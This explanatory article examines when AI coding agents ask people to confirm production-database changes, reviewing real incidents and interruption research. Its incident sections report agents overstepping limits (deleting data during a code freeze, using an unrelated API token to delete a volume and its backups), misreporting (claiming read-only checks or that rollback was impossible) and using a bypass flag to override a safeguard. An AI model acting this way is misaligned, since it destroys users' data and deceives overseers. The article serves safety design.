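# When and how AI agents should ask people to confirm changes to production databases

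## What is a confirmation prompt for an agent's database action, and when can it appear?

A confirmation prompt is a request that a person approve or refuse a specific action before an AI agent carries it out. Agents that write code and run infrastructure often hold working credentials for live databases, and a single wrong command can erase a company's customer records, so many agent tools ask first. How much a prompt helps depends on the quality of the person's answer, which may depend on how far the agent has got, what the person was doing when the prompt appeared, and how many similar prompts came before it. Most experiments on these factors concern security warnings and app permissions, so applying their results to databases requires some justification.

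### Agents, tool calls and the databases they reach

An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In a tool call, the model names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a shell command or a database query, and ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate real software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from chatbots by their output. A mistake that often remains text when a chatbot makes it can delete a file or leak a secret when an agent makes it.

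The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the inputs before sending them. These recommendations use the word "SHOULD" rather than the "MUST" of the protocol's binding rules, so a product can follow the standard without including confirmation prompts.

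A production database is the one that a running service and its customers depend on. Teams also keep test and staging copies, where a mistake does little harm. For an agent, the only difference between production and a copy may be the connection string, a line of text with an address and a password, usually kept in a settings file. Sundarani (2026), in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database*, a guide published by the database-tool company Prisma, warns that an agent without instructions will run its experiments against whatever connection string it finds.

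### How far anyone can undo a database change

A database stores data in tables made of rows, and its schema describes those tables and their columns. (In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, "schema" also means a container for a set of tables.) Two mechanisms let people undo a change.

A transaction is a group of commands that takes effect as a whole or not at all. It starts with BEGIN and becomes permanent with COMMIT. PostgreSQL's manual explains that until then, other transactions cannot see the changes, and ROLLBACK cancels them. Outside a transaction block, PostgreSQL commits each command as soon as it succeeds, so this protection exists only if someone opened a transaction first.

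After a commit, recovery needs a backup. Restoring a snapshot returns the database to its state when the snapshot was taken and loses all later changes. Point-in-time recovery can restore the database to a chosen moment by starting from a base backup and replaying a continuous log of later changes. According to PostgreSQL's manual, that moment can be any time since the base backup. Someone must have enabled this beforehand; *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the hosting company Railway, notes that enabling it today does not allow a restore to yesterday. On Railway, the restored copy starts up beside the damaged original, and a person must then check it and either copy the missing rows back or move the service over to it.

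How much these mechanisms help depends heavily on the command. An unfiltered DELETE, which has no WHERE clause to select particular rows, removes every row and leaves what PostgreSQL's *DELETE* page describes as a valid but empty table. A rollback restores the rows if the transaction is still open, but after the commit they can be restored only from a backup.

Deleting a table removes its structure along with its rows, and whether a rollback can reverse this depends on the database product. PostgreSQL can roll back the deletion of a table but not of a whole database, according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL*. In MySQL, a rollback generally cannot undo creating, altering or deleting a table, according to MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back*. Such a statement can also trigger an implicit commit, which makes permanent any changes already made in the open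 transaction, according to the PostgreSQL wiki.

According to Prisma's *Development and production*, Prisma's reset command drops the schema (on MySQL, the whole database), creates a new one with the same name, reapplies every recorded change to its structure and runs any scripts that load starter data. The result has the right tables and columns and perhaps a few sample rows, so a quick look might not reveal that the customers' data is gone. Recovering that data requires restoring it from a backup.

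Deleting a storage volume can remove its backups too. Railway's *Using Volumes* defines a volume as the persistent storage behind a hosted service, and wiping one on Railway deletes all its backups. Railway's guide names exports kept elsewhere as the only backup layer that survives the deletion of a volume or project. There may be a grace period, but it has depended on how the volume was deleted. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion in April 2026, a Railway employee explained that a command through the programming interface, the route agents tend to use, deleted a volume immediately and permanently, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours for recovery. Railway seems to have since extended the grace period to the programming interface. An automated support reply in a later thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, describes a 48-hour window for volumes that still hold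 data, in a case where the customer had used the command line and the programming interface.

A destructive action is a command that deletes or overwrites data in a way that nobody can undo without a backup. The unfiltered DELETE becomes destructive when it is committed. The volume deletion is destructive and may also delete the backup.

### A new column that turns into a reset

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a delivery-note column to the orders table of a web shop. The shop uses Prisma, which stores each schema change as a migration, a small file of commands, and records in the database which migrations have been applied. A month ago, a colleague fixed a slow page by changing the live database by hand, so its schema no longer matches the migration history. Prisma's *Troubleshooting* guide calls this schema drift. The project's settings file contains the production connection string.

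The agent edits the schema file and runs `prisma migrate dev`, the command that creates and applies a migration. Prisma replays the migration history in a scratch database, detects the mismatch and prompts for a reset. Echobind's *Make Prisma Ignore a Migration Change* reproduces a real prompt of this kind, triggered by an edited migration. The prompt names the database and its address and ends with "Do you want to continue? All data will be lost." The agent now proposes `prisma migrate reset --force`. The `--force` flag skips Prisma's own confirmation prompt.

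This proposal is more reasonable than it sounds. Prisma's guide presents a reset as an ordinary way to fix drift in a development database, and Sundarani writes that more than one developer has watched an agent conclude that a reset was the cleanest fix. On a test copy, a reset may well be the cleanest fix. But the text of the reset command doesn't show which database it will empty, and Prisma's documentation rules out both `migrate dev` and `migrate reset` in production. The proper command there is `migrate deploy`, which applies pending migrations without resetting anything. The agent could have prepared the new column on a test copy and then deployed it without losing any orders.

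### Where in the task the agent could ask

The agent could ask through a plan approval, in which the person makes one decision on a described sequence of actions before any of them runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode that does this. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, and that in ordinary sessions the program blocks edits until the person approves the plan. For the web shop, the plan would probably read "add the column, generate the migration, apply it". It would include the reset only if the agent had looked for drift while planning. Chen and colleagues make the general point that the relevant state of live software may be hidden or already stale, and that permission prompts appear after the agent has formed its plan. A developer who approves the three-step plan has not considered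 a reset, yet one option in Claude Code's dialogue approves the plan and lets the work proceed without routine prompts.

Asking before each command closes that gap, but the developer has to answer many prompts. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer would see a prompt for the schema edit, another for `migrate dev`, perhaps several more as the agent investigated the drift, and then one for the reset that looked much like the others. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of an alternative, says that with so many approvals nobody can start a large task and walk away. On several subscription plans, Claude Code now starts in auto mode, where a second model, called a permission classifier, takes over most of the reviewing and allows or blocks actions.

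A narrower scheme prompts the user just before the irreversible command. Claude Code lets users write "ask rules" for particular commands, which force a prompt even in modes that otherwise skip prompts. Since August 2025, according to Sundarani, Prisma's command-line tool has detected when a popular coding agent invokes it. If the agent attempts the forced reset, the command fails and returns instructions to explain the action to the user and get explicit consent, which the agent then passes back through a named setting. This would catch the reset in the example, but it covers only Prisma's own commands, so an agent can still delete a table through a general database client. It also relies on the agent to pass along the user's consent, which is presumably why Sundarani's suggested rules forbid the agent to approve its own actions.

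With a transaction, an agent can also ask after running a command but before committing it. In PostgreSQL, it could open a transaction, run a DELETE, and show the person the actual number of rows deleted before asking whether to commit. If the person refused, the agent could undo the deletion with one rollback, though other work on the same rows might have to wait while they decide. Deleting a volume can't be paused for confirmation this way.

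Last, the agent can report after it acts. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files freely and the developer reviews the changes later. This is often reasonable for code, because version control keeps the old text. But after an agent resets a production database, the report is only a notification, and a person who objects can at most start a restore.

### Two meanings of timing

All of these moments are points in the agent's task, but timing can also be described by what the person is doing when the prompt arrives. Someone watching the terminal can see the drift message. Someone who started the job an hour ago may have moved on to another primary task, such as writing an email, which the prompt interrupts. Claude Code can show permission prompts on the web or in a phone app, so the person may be nowhere near the project.

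A prompt can come at the right point in the agent's task but at a bad time for the person, or the reverse. A prompt placed just before the reset is well timed for the task but may reach the developer in the middle of a meeting. A plan approval comes early, perhaps too early to mention the reset, but the developer is usually paying attention because they have just typed the request. The agent's designers directly control when in the task a prompt appears, but they often know very little about what the person is doing. A scheme that improves one sort of timing can worsen the other. For example, long unattended runs produce few prompts, but each is likely to interrupt the person while they are doing something else.

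### What the person can answer, and what silence does

A considered approval is one where the person read the request, compared it with what they know and agreed. It can still be wrong, since the developer may read the reset prompt carefully and not recognise the address as production. A reflexive approval is a "yes" given without that check, to dismiss the prompt or because the last ten requests were harmless. If the log records only the "yes", nobody can tell afterwards which kind of approval it was.

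Refusal blocks the action, and what happens next depends on the product. In Connic, a platform for running agents, a refusal ends the run with an error by default, but a team can choose to let the run continue, in which case the agent receives the refusal as the tool's result. This is useful when the agent should look for a safer way to add the column, but the agent could also try to cause the same loss another way, such as by deleting the tables one by one.

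The person may also leave the prompt unanswered, because they are away, did not notice it or meant to come back to it. An unanswered prompt is safe only if the agent waits or stops. Preloop, a service that adds approvals to tool calls, makes the agent wait by default until someone decides (*Async approvals*). Preloop says most client programs give up after 30 to 60 seconds, while a human answer can take minutes, so it also offers a mode in which the agent receives a "pending" status and checks back later. A worked sample in *What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) repeats the question after a timeout and denies the action after the final attempt. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, describes passing an expired request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation. When Claude Code runs fully unattended, it denies the few calls that would still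 have prompted a person.

Having a prompt doesn't guarantee any of this. In a3s-code-core, a software library for building agents, the action after a timeout is a setting, and a team that adopts such a library has to check how it is set. If the developer is at lunch when the reset prompt appears, a denial on timeout leaves the orders intact and the column unwritten, while an approval on timeout empties the table without anyone having decided to do so. An agent that gets no answer about `migrate reset` and then drops the tables through a database client also hasn't waited or stopped, because stopping has to cover the effect as well as the command.

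## When agents have damaged production databases, had anyone been asked?

Most published accounts of an agent damaging a production database mention no confirmation prompt. In the two most widely reported cases, the owner had written rules for the agent about getting permission, and the agent went ahead without it. In another case, the owner agreed to the destructive command, but only in conversation, because he had switched off the enforced prompts. Most of the evidence comes from the people affected or from companies with a product to sell. Few accounts describe what the person was doing when the command ran.

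### Rules that told the agent to ask

Replit is a service where people build and host software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of executives and companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) quotes "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" from the project's instruction file. *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (SFist, 2025) mentions another instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Together, these instructions told the agent to ask for confirmation before every change, but nothing in the software made a command wait for Lemkin's answer.

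According to Tianzhou, who writes for a database-tool vendor, the agent got some empty query results and ran `npm run db:push` at 4:26 AM, which dropped every table. Commands with names like this usually make a database match the schema in the project's code, and they can delete whatever no longer fits. Lemkin probably wasn't there to answer a prompt anyway. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes him ordering the freeze and later returning to find the data erased. In a post reprinted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he refers to a deletion "between my last session and now".

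The loss isn't in much doubt, since Replit's chief executive apologised for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Many of the details are less certain, including the much-quoted claim that the agent "panicked", because they come from the agent's answers when Lemkin questioned it afterwards. The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible, but The Register reports that the rollback worked. If the agent was wrong about something Lemkin could test, its account of its own reasons doesn't deserve much trust.

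Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and said the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that users of such apps could not enforce one. That seems right for a freeze that exists only as text the model reads, because the model can still produce a forbidden tool call and the software will still run it. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database, although changes it makes to the structure of the development copy still reach production when the user publishes.

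Nine months later PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, lost its database to an agent that also had written rules. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened on 24 April 2026. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, running in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. For this it needed an API token, a string that serves as a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The volume held the production database, and deleting it also deleted its backups, all within nine seconds.

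Crane is emphatic that Railway's programming interface had "No confirmation step", and Railway agrees on this point. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the interface treated the agent's authenticated request like one from any deployment script and deleted the volume immediately, without the dashboard's 48-hour recovery window.

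Cursor could also have shown a prompt before the agent sent anything to Railway. Crane lists the protections that Cursor advertises, including a guardrail against destructive shell commands and a read-only planning mode, but he doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. So there is good evidence that Railway showed no prompt, but it is only likely that Cursor showed none. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) does report that the agent ignored "a prompt warning" about destructive actions. That phrase probably refers to the written rules, because neither Crane's post nor the agent's text, which Business Today reprints, mentions a warning on a screen.

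Those rules were narrower than the coverage suggests. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands (git is a version-control program for code) unless the user explicitly requests them. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a request to a hosting company. The agent still treated the deletion as a violation and said it should have asked first. Crane says the quoted rule matches both Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules. As with Replit, the model produced this explanation on request, so it can't establish why the agent acted.

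Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers spent their Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Business Today, he had posted by 27 April that the lost data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. He adds that Railway keeps its own off-site backups in case of disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The Railway employee's reply in *Postgress volume lost* made clear that other customers couldn't count on a recovery.

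Crane also complains that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the token creation process didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Railway responded to the incident by adding a delay rather than a confirmation prompt. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a changelog entry of 1 May, confirms that deletions through the programming interface now also wait 48 hours, and gives the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason.

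### Commands that ran with no known prompt

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, describes one case in *Incident 1676* (2026). On 28 July 2026, a developer had Claude Opus 5 repair the schema of a personal project. The developer had given the agent access to the production database, which was hosted by Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting company. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema and may need a scratch database, called the shadow database, to do so. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

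*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article on Prisma's own blog, reports that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, so Prisma showed no prompt in this incident. Claude Code might have shown one before running the command, but the incident entry mentions none. The only evidence for the case is a single developer's Reddit post and other people's retellings of it.

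The content company Wisp had already described the same mistake, with much better evidence. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July 2026, reconstructs the loss from two independent records, Claude Code's saved transcript of the session and the database itself. The transcript shows the agent running `prisma migrate diff` at 14:32:39 with production as both the database to inspect and the shadow database. The database's tables were newly created rather than emptied, and their earliest user account dates from 72 seconds after the command, when somebody logged in and the service treated them as a new user. The production password had come from a settings file that a developer left behind after an earlier debugging session.

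Just before the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was healthy and that it had changed nothing. Wisp doesn't mention an approval prompt or anyone watching, and doesn't say how Claude Code's permissions were set. So although this case has the best record here of what ran, it's still unclear whether anyone approved it.

A confirmation prompt might not have prevented the damage at Wisp. The person would have seen a command whose name suggests a comparison, next to an assurance that it was read-only. But the command included `$PROD` twice, the second time as the shadow database, and someone who knew what Prisma does with a shadow database could have caught the mistake.

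Madden also retells a user's report on GitHub in which a request to change one schema field ended with 87 dropped tables. The project's settings pointed at production. In Madden's account, the tool blocked the change with a warning, but the error message included the flag that would bypass the block, as such messages often do, and the agent used it. If this is accurate, the agent overrode a safeguard meant for a person. But the account is a second-hand summary in an article promoting a new version of Prisma, and it doesn't say whether the agent's own program had asked the user anything. The incident shouldn't count as a case of either a missing prompt or an approved one.

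*Critical Bug Report*, a complaint on Google's developer forum about its coding tool Antigravity, provides even less evidence, because the user doesn't say whether the agent asked for confirmation. The user was trying to fix an administrator's access to an app, stopped a command that had failed to connect, and found the whole database wiped. The agent said it had tried to reset a password.

In *I let Claude Code run --dangerously-skip-permissions on my production DB*, 강해수 describes a near miss in which Claude Code changed a production database without asking. 강해수 had used the flag in the title to turn off permission prompts, believing that the session was connected to staging, but a mistake in the settings had connected it to production. The migration happened to add a column rather than remove one, so no data was lost.

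### When somebody did say yes

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with free courses on data and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026 he was setting up a second website with Claude Code and Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform keeps a record of what it manages, called the state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything in that record. There are two first-hand accounts of what followed: Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and an interview with him, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

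The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and started to create all of it again. Grigorev noticed something was wrong when the plan listed about a hundred new resources instead of the five or six he expected. By then the agent was already creating them, because he was running it in the mode that skips permission prompts. He stopped it and told it to remove only the new resources, leave production alone and show him the list first. While it was deleting the duplicates, he went to the old computer to get the state file.

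The agent unpacked that file into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice. Terraform's record now covered the live course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the resources one at a time. In his own account, Grigorev says this looked logical and he didn't stop it. In the interview he recalls thinking "Let's nuke it", and Rootly's summary refers to the command "he approved".

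The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its automatic backups. AWS had a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored the database from it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but the course data was intact until he let the destroy command run.

This may not count as a confirmation prompt, because the agent announced what it would do and the command would have run even if Grigorev hadn't replied. His timeline also mentions a Terraform "auto-approve" command, which suggests that Terraform's own request for a "yes" was switched off too. The announcement gave a reason for the command but didn't list what it would delete. A prompt that waited for an answer might well have changed the outcome earlier in the evening, when Grigorev spotted the hundred resources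 and the agent didn't wait for him to react. It's less clear that one would have helped at the end, because he agreed with the plan and didn't know that the record it relied on had changed.

People also approve this kind of loss when no agent is involved. In *URGENT*, a plea for help in Prisma's online community, Bila (2025) reports the loss of more than 180 research protocols on 29 June 2025. Bila was trying to create a migration and got warnings about schema drift. Prisma suggested a reset and warned that "All data will be lost", and Bila went ahead, on the production database and with no local backups. This is close to the web-shop example, except that a person typed the commands. The warning was plainly worded and reached Bila in the middle of work Bila had started. One person's report can't show how often such warnings work, but it does show that good timing isn't enough to make a warning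 effective.

### Approval during unrelated work

There seems to be no documented case of someone approving an agent's destructive database command while busy with something unrelated. Grigorev's case comes closest. During the cleanup, he had stepped away to another computer to fetch the state file, and by his own description he was "half-watching the website" around the time it went down. But both activities were apparently part of the same job. He may have missed the unpacking because his attention was elsewhere, but he accepted the destroy command because he thought it covered only the duplicates. He might have thought the same if he had been watching the terminal closely.

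The cases provide very little evidence about when agents should send prompts, because these agents didn't send any. If Replit had sent Lemkin a request at 4:26 AM, he might have refused it, approved it half asleep or found it in the morning, and the record gives no reason to think any of these more likely than the others. It is also unclear how Crane would have responded to a request at PocketOS, since he doesn't say what he was doing that afternoon. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, so its request might have described the volume as a staging volume, and Crane could have approved it even if he had read it with his full attention.

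The cases do support the narrower claim that an instruction to ask first is not the same as a confirmation prompt, since agents have deleted production data despite such instructions. The remedy is to make the software hold the command until someone answers, or to give the agent no access to production.

Approvals given during other work may not be rare, even though no case has been reported. Someone who clicked "yes" in the middle of an email has less reason to publish the story than someone whose agent never asked, and may not remember the click. A log would normally show the approval but not the email. Grigorev's consent is public because he was unusually frank about it, but his two accounts describe it differently.

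A confirmation prompt that works also leaves no incident to report. A developer who notices the production address in a reset request and refuses it has lost nothing, and will probably carry on working. Incident reports therefore can't show what share of dangerous requests people refuse, or whether that share falls when the request interrupts something else.

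## Do people judge a prompt worse when it interrupts them?

People probably do judge a prompt worse when it interrupts them, though the evidence comes from security warnings, not databases. In one laboratory experiment, people answered about 23% of permission warnings wrongly while they were trying to remember a number, and about 9% when the warning came just after they had recalled it. A larger online experiment by the same researchers found that timing had an even bigger effect on whether people ignored a message, but that is a different mistake from approving something dangerous. Neither experiment studied developers at work.

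### Two explanations of dual-task interference

Dual-task interference is the loss of performance when two tasks compete for the same attention or memory. It happens even when both tasks are easy. Most research on it has measured harm to the primary task, the one the person was doing when interrupted. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) reports broad agreement that interruptions slow that task and increase errors.

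A confirmation prompt is an interrupting task, and the survey describes the findings on interrupting tasks as less clear. Bailey and Konstan found that people finished a small task faster when it interrupted them than when they did it on its own, perhaps because they wanted to get back to their main task. Researchers who study mental load, however, assume that performance on the second task drops, and they use the drop to measure how demanding the first task is. Both can be true if people hurry and make more mistakes, and a quick but wrong answer to a confirmation prompt has little value.

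In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) set out to measure how well people handle the interrupting message itself. They start from two models of why interference occurs.

Suppose a developer is working out why some orders in the web shop cost one cent too much. They suspect two functions both round the discount, and are keeping a couple of values in mind while they read the second. An agent adding the delivery-note column now asks to run `prisma migrate reset --force` and shows a database address. To answer well, the developer has to remember what a reset does and which address belongs to production.

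In the capacity-sharing model, all current tasks draw on a limited supply of mental capacity. The developer is using much of it on the bug, so only the rest is available for the prompt. They read the address but don't think about it hard enough to recognise it.

According to the bottleneck model, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time. If the bug and the prompt both need the same operation, the developer can't recall which address is production until they stop thinking about the bug. They can either stop and answer correctly but late, or answer without recalling the address. Jenkins and colleagues add a variant in which the person switches to the message but puts less effort into it because they expect to switch straight back.

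Both models predict that people answer worse in the middle of a task than after it. They also allow for a small drop in performance after the task, since switching tasks takes some effort. Jenkins and colleagues derive each of their predictions from both models, so their results can't show which is right.

### Permission warnings with a number in mind

For the first experiment, Jenkins and colleagues recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 from a university community. The warnings listed the permissions a browser extension requested and resembled the ones Chrome displays when someone installs an extension. Participants first learned which permissions counted as malicious and repeated a quiz until they had classified every one correctly. They were then supposed to reject any warning that listed a malicious permission and accept the rest.

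Each person saw 54 warnings, 18 in each of three conditions, and the order of the conditions was random. In the interrupted condition, participants studied a seven-digit code for five seconds. A warning then replaced the code, and they had about seven seconds to accept or reject the warning. Then they had to pick the code out of a list. In the after-task condition, they picked out the code before answering the warning. In the remaining condition, they saw only warnings.

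Participants answered 22.92% of the warnings wrongly (99 of 432) in the interrupted condition, 8.80% (38 of 432) in the after-task condition and 7.41% (32 of 432) when they had no other task. The interrupted condition differed significantly from each of the others, but the difference between those two was small enough to be chance. Showing the warning just after the recall question instead of just before it removed about nine-tenths of the extra errors.

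This is good evidence that holding something in mind can impair a decision about a warning, but the error rate combines two kinds of mistake. Jenkins and colleagues counted any answer that went against the training, so the 22.92% includes both wrong accepts and wrong rejects, which they don't report separately. On a production database, a wrong refusal delays a change such as adding a column, while a wrong approval may delete the orders table. The most important measure for the database is the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses, but these figures don't let us calculate it. A participant who rejected everything while interrupted would have scored badly in this study, even though a reviewer who did the same would let no dangerous change through.

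The statistics also deserve some caution because the reported test values match a calculation that treats all 432 answers in a condition as independent, although they came from only 24 people. A few participants who handled the interruption very badly could account for many of the 99 errors. A test that compared each person with themselves would be more convincing, though a gap this large would quite likely still be significant.

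Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was artificial. They think they trained their participants more thoroughly than companies usually train staff, and few people see 54 warnings of the same kind in an hour. That much repetition may also have changed the answers. How checking declines as prompts accumulate is a separate question, but the random order of the conditions should at least have stopped the repetition from favouring one condition.

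### What the brain scans add

Jenkins and colleagues scanned participants' brains during these tasks, using blood flow as a sign of activity. They focused on the medial temporal lobe, which people need to recall facts. It was less active when participants answered a warning while holding the code in memory than when warnings were their only task. The participants whose activity fell the most also tended to have the largest increase in wrong answers. The change in activity accounted for about 27% of the variation in that increase.

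The quiz showed that everyone had learned the list of malicious permissions, so the wrong answers in the interrupted condition don't seem to come from ignorance. The scans showed lower activity in a memory region, which fits the idea that people knew the list but failed to consult it. The lower activity doesn't explain why they failed, because a participant who lacked the capacity to search their memory and one who was rushing to get back to the code would probably both have less activity there.

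The scans provide less evidence about the benefit of waiting until a task is over. The researchers compared activity during warnings in the interrupted condition with activity in the after-task condition while participants were rehearsing the code, with no warning on the screen. Higher activity during rehearsal reflects remembering a number, not judging a warning. A more relevant supplementary analysis found comparable activity when a warning followed a task and when warnings were the only task. But with 24 participants, it could easily have missed a real difference.

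The link between brain activity and errors has the same problem. The 27% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, and with a sample of 24, the standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.76. The brain-imaging result therefore makes the memory explanation more plausible but adds little to the behavioural finding, and it gives no reason to expect similar error rates in another setting.

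### A browser message at nine moments

The second experiment was much larger and more realistic. It used the message from Google's Chrome Cleanup Tool, which tells people that unwanted software has tampered with their computer and offers to remove it. Jenkins and colleagues recruited 856 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1 each for about six minutes' work.

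The participants thought they were helping to build an archive of online videos. They watched a 30-second commercial, went to another website, entered the video's address and wrote a summary of at least 25 words. They waited ten seconds while the site supposedly processed the video, then copied a confirmation code to another page to get paid. Each person saw the cleanup message once, at one of nine moments. The researchers expected five of these moments, which Chrome's security engineers helped choose, to be quiet, and the other four fell in the middle of an activity.

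| When the message appeared | Expected interference | Participants | Ignored the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | Low | 95 | 22.11% |
| Waiting while the site processed the video | Low | 94 | 24.47% |
| After the video | Low | 96 | 43.75% |
| When the first page loaded | Low | 96 | 44.79% |
| On switching to another website | Low | 95 | 46.32% |
| On the way to close the window | High | 94 | 74.47% |
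| While typing the summary | High | 95 | 77.89% |
| During the video | High | 97 | 79.38% |
| While transferring the confirmation code | High | 94 | 87.23% |

People ignored the message less at every quiet moment than at any busy one. These differences remained significant after the researchers controlled for how long the message had been on the screen. Overall, 36% of participants ignored it at the quiet moments and 80% at the busy ones. Among the quiet moments, people who were waiting for something ignored the message about half as often as people who had just finished one task or were about to start another. Having nothing else to do seems to help more than merely being between tasks, which matters for when an agent should ask.

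The experiment measured inattention, not bad judgement. Participants "disregarded" the message only if they clicked neither of its buttons. Someone who clicked "Dismiss" without reading a word counted as having responded, and so did someone who read the message carefully and ran the tool. Jenkins and colleagues had a sensible reason for counting dismissals as responses, since some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message because they suspected that it was malware itself, which is a thoughtful response.

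People could ignore the cleanup message and keep using the page underneath it, with no immediate consequence. A confirmation prompt usually holds up the agent's change until someone approves it, so the dangerous response is a reflexive "yes". The 87.23% doesn't measure how often people give one. *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016), BYU's press release, reports that nearly 90% of people ignore important security messages that come at the wrong times. That figure describes the worst of the nine moments, and readers could easily mistake it for a rate of bad decisions.

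The researchers also chose a message that could safely wait. Removing unwanted software a minute later does little harm, so Chrome could hold the message until the video ended. They note that some warnings can't be postponed, such as a browser's warning about an insecure connection. An agent's request to change a database can usually wait, as the cleanup message could. The web shop can do without a delivery-note column for another ten minutes, although the agent may have nothing else to do in the meantime.

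The experiment comes closest to separating considered answers from reflexive ones in its record of how the 380 people who clicked a button moved the mouse. Those who saw the message at a quiet moment moved more slowly and took a less direct path, which Jenkins and colleagues interpret as a sign of reading and thinking. But only 77 of the 380 had seen it at a busy moment, and they may have been an unusual group, since most people interrupted at busy moments didn't respond. Someone halfway through typing a sentence might also move the mouse quickly whether or not they had read the message.

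Besides dual-task interference, irritation could explain the results in the table. Indiana University's *Fear as a complex emotion* (2025) summarises research on this influence. Designers often write security notifications to frighten people a little, but the timing may annoy them instead, and annoyed people may reject a message they understood. People who saw the cleanup message while copying the code they needed to get paid had good reason to be annoyed. If irritation caused much of the effect, better timing would still help, but the brain scans from the first experiment would do little to explain why.

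BYU adds that the cleanup tool's developers put better timing on their list of planned improvements. This shows that Google's engineers took the finding seriously, but the press release includes no results from real Chrome users, so it isn't evidence that the change worked.

### Other tests of timing and distraction

*Press accept to update now* (Williams, Morgan and Joinson, 2017) comes closer to the mistake that matters for a database, because it counted how many simulated update messages people accepted. In the experiment, 87 psychology students memorised strings of nine letters and numbers. In nine of the 36 rounds, a message urging an immediate software update appeared before the student could write the string down, and stayed until they accepted or declined it. Some messages looked genuine, some imitated a known company but contained a spelling error and a wrong web address, and the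 rest named no sender. Afterwards, the students saw the same messages in a questionnaire, with unlimited time and nothing to memorise.

Students accepted about 56% of the messages without a sender during the memory task, but only 27% afterwards. Acceptance of the imitations fell from 63% to 55%, and acceptance of the genuine-looking messages rose from 66% to 72%, but neither change was significant. So students were better at noticing a missing sender when they had time, but they still often missed the errors in the imitations. A developer who wasn't busy with another task would presumably also have trouble noticing that an address was production if the prompt gave no obvious sign of it.

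Some of the drop from 56% to 27%, though, may be due to the questionnaire rather than the end of the memory task. The questionnaire always came second, so the students had already seen each message once. It also asked whether they would "ordinarily" accept the message and why, and having to give a reason could have made them more suspicious. During the task, the students spent an average of five to six seconds on a message, so most probably weren't dismissing it instantly.

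In *Understanding negotiated anti-malware interruption effects on user decision quality in endpoint security*, Tan, Goode and Richardson (2021) tested whether people do better when they can put off an interruption. Forty students solved puzzles about the order of shapes while pop-ups in the style of anti-malware software interrupted them. Some pop-ups demanded an immediate answer, and others began as a small notification that the student could open later. In the harder puzzles, students made an average of 0.70 errors with immediate pop-ups and 0.40 with deferrable ones. In the easy puzzles, the averages hardly differed.

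In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the errors people made were in puzzles, and the pop-ups contained an arithmetic problem rather than a security decision. The experiment therefore doesn't support their conclusion that forcing people to respond at once encourages bad security decisions. The results do suggest that a prompt disrupts a developer's primary task, such as fixing a bug, less if the developer can postpone it. But the experiment didn't test whether developers would judge the postponed prompt any better.

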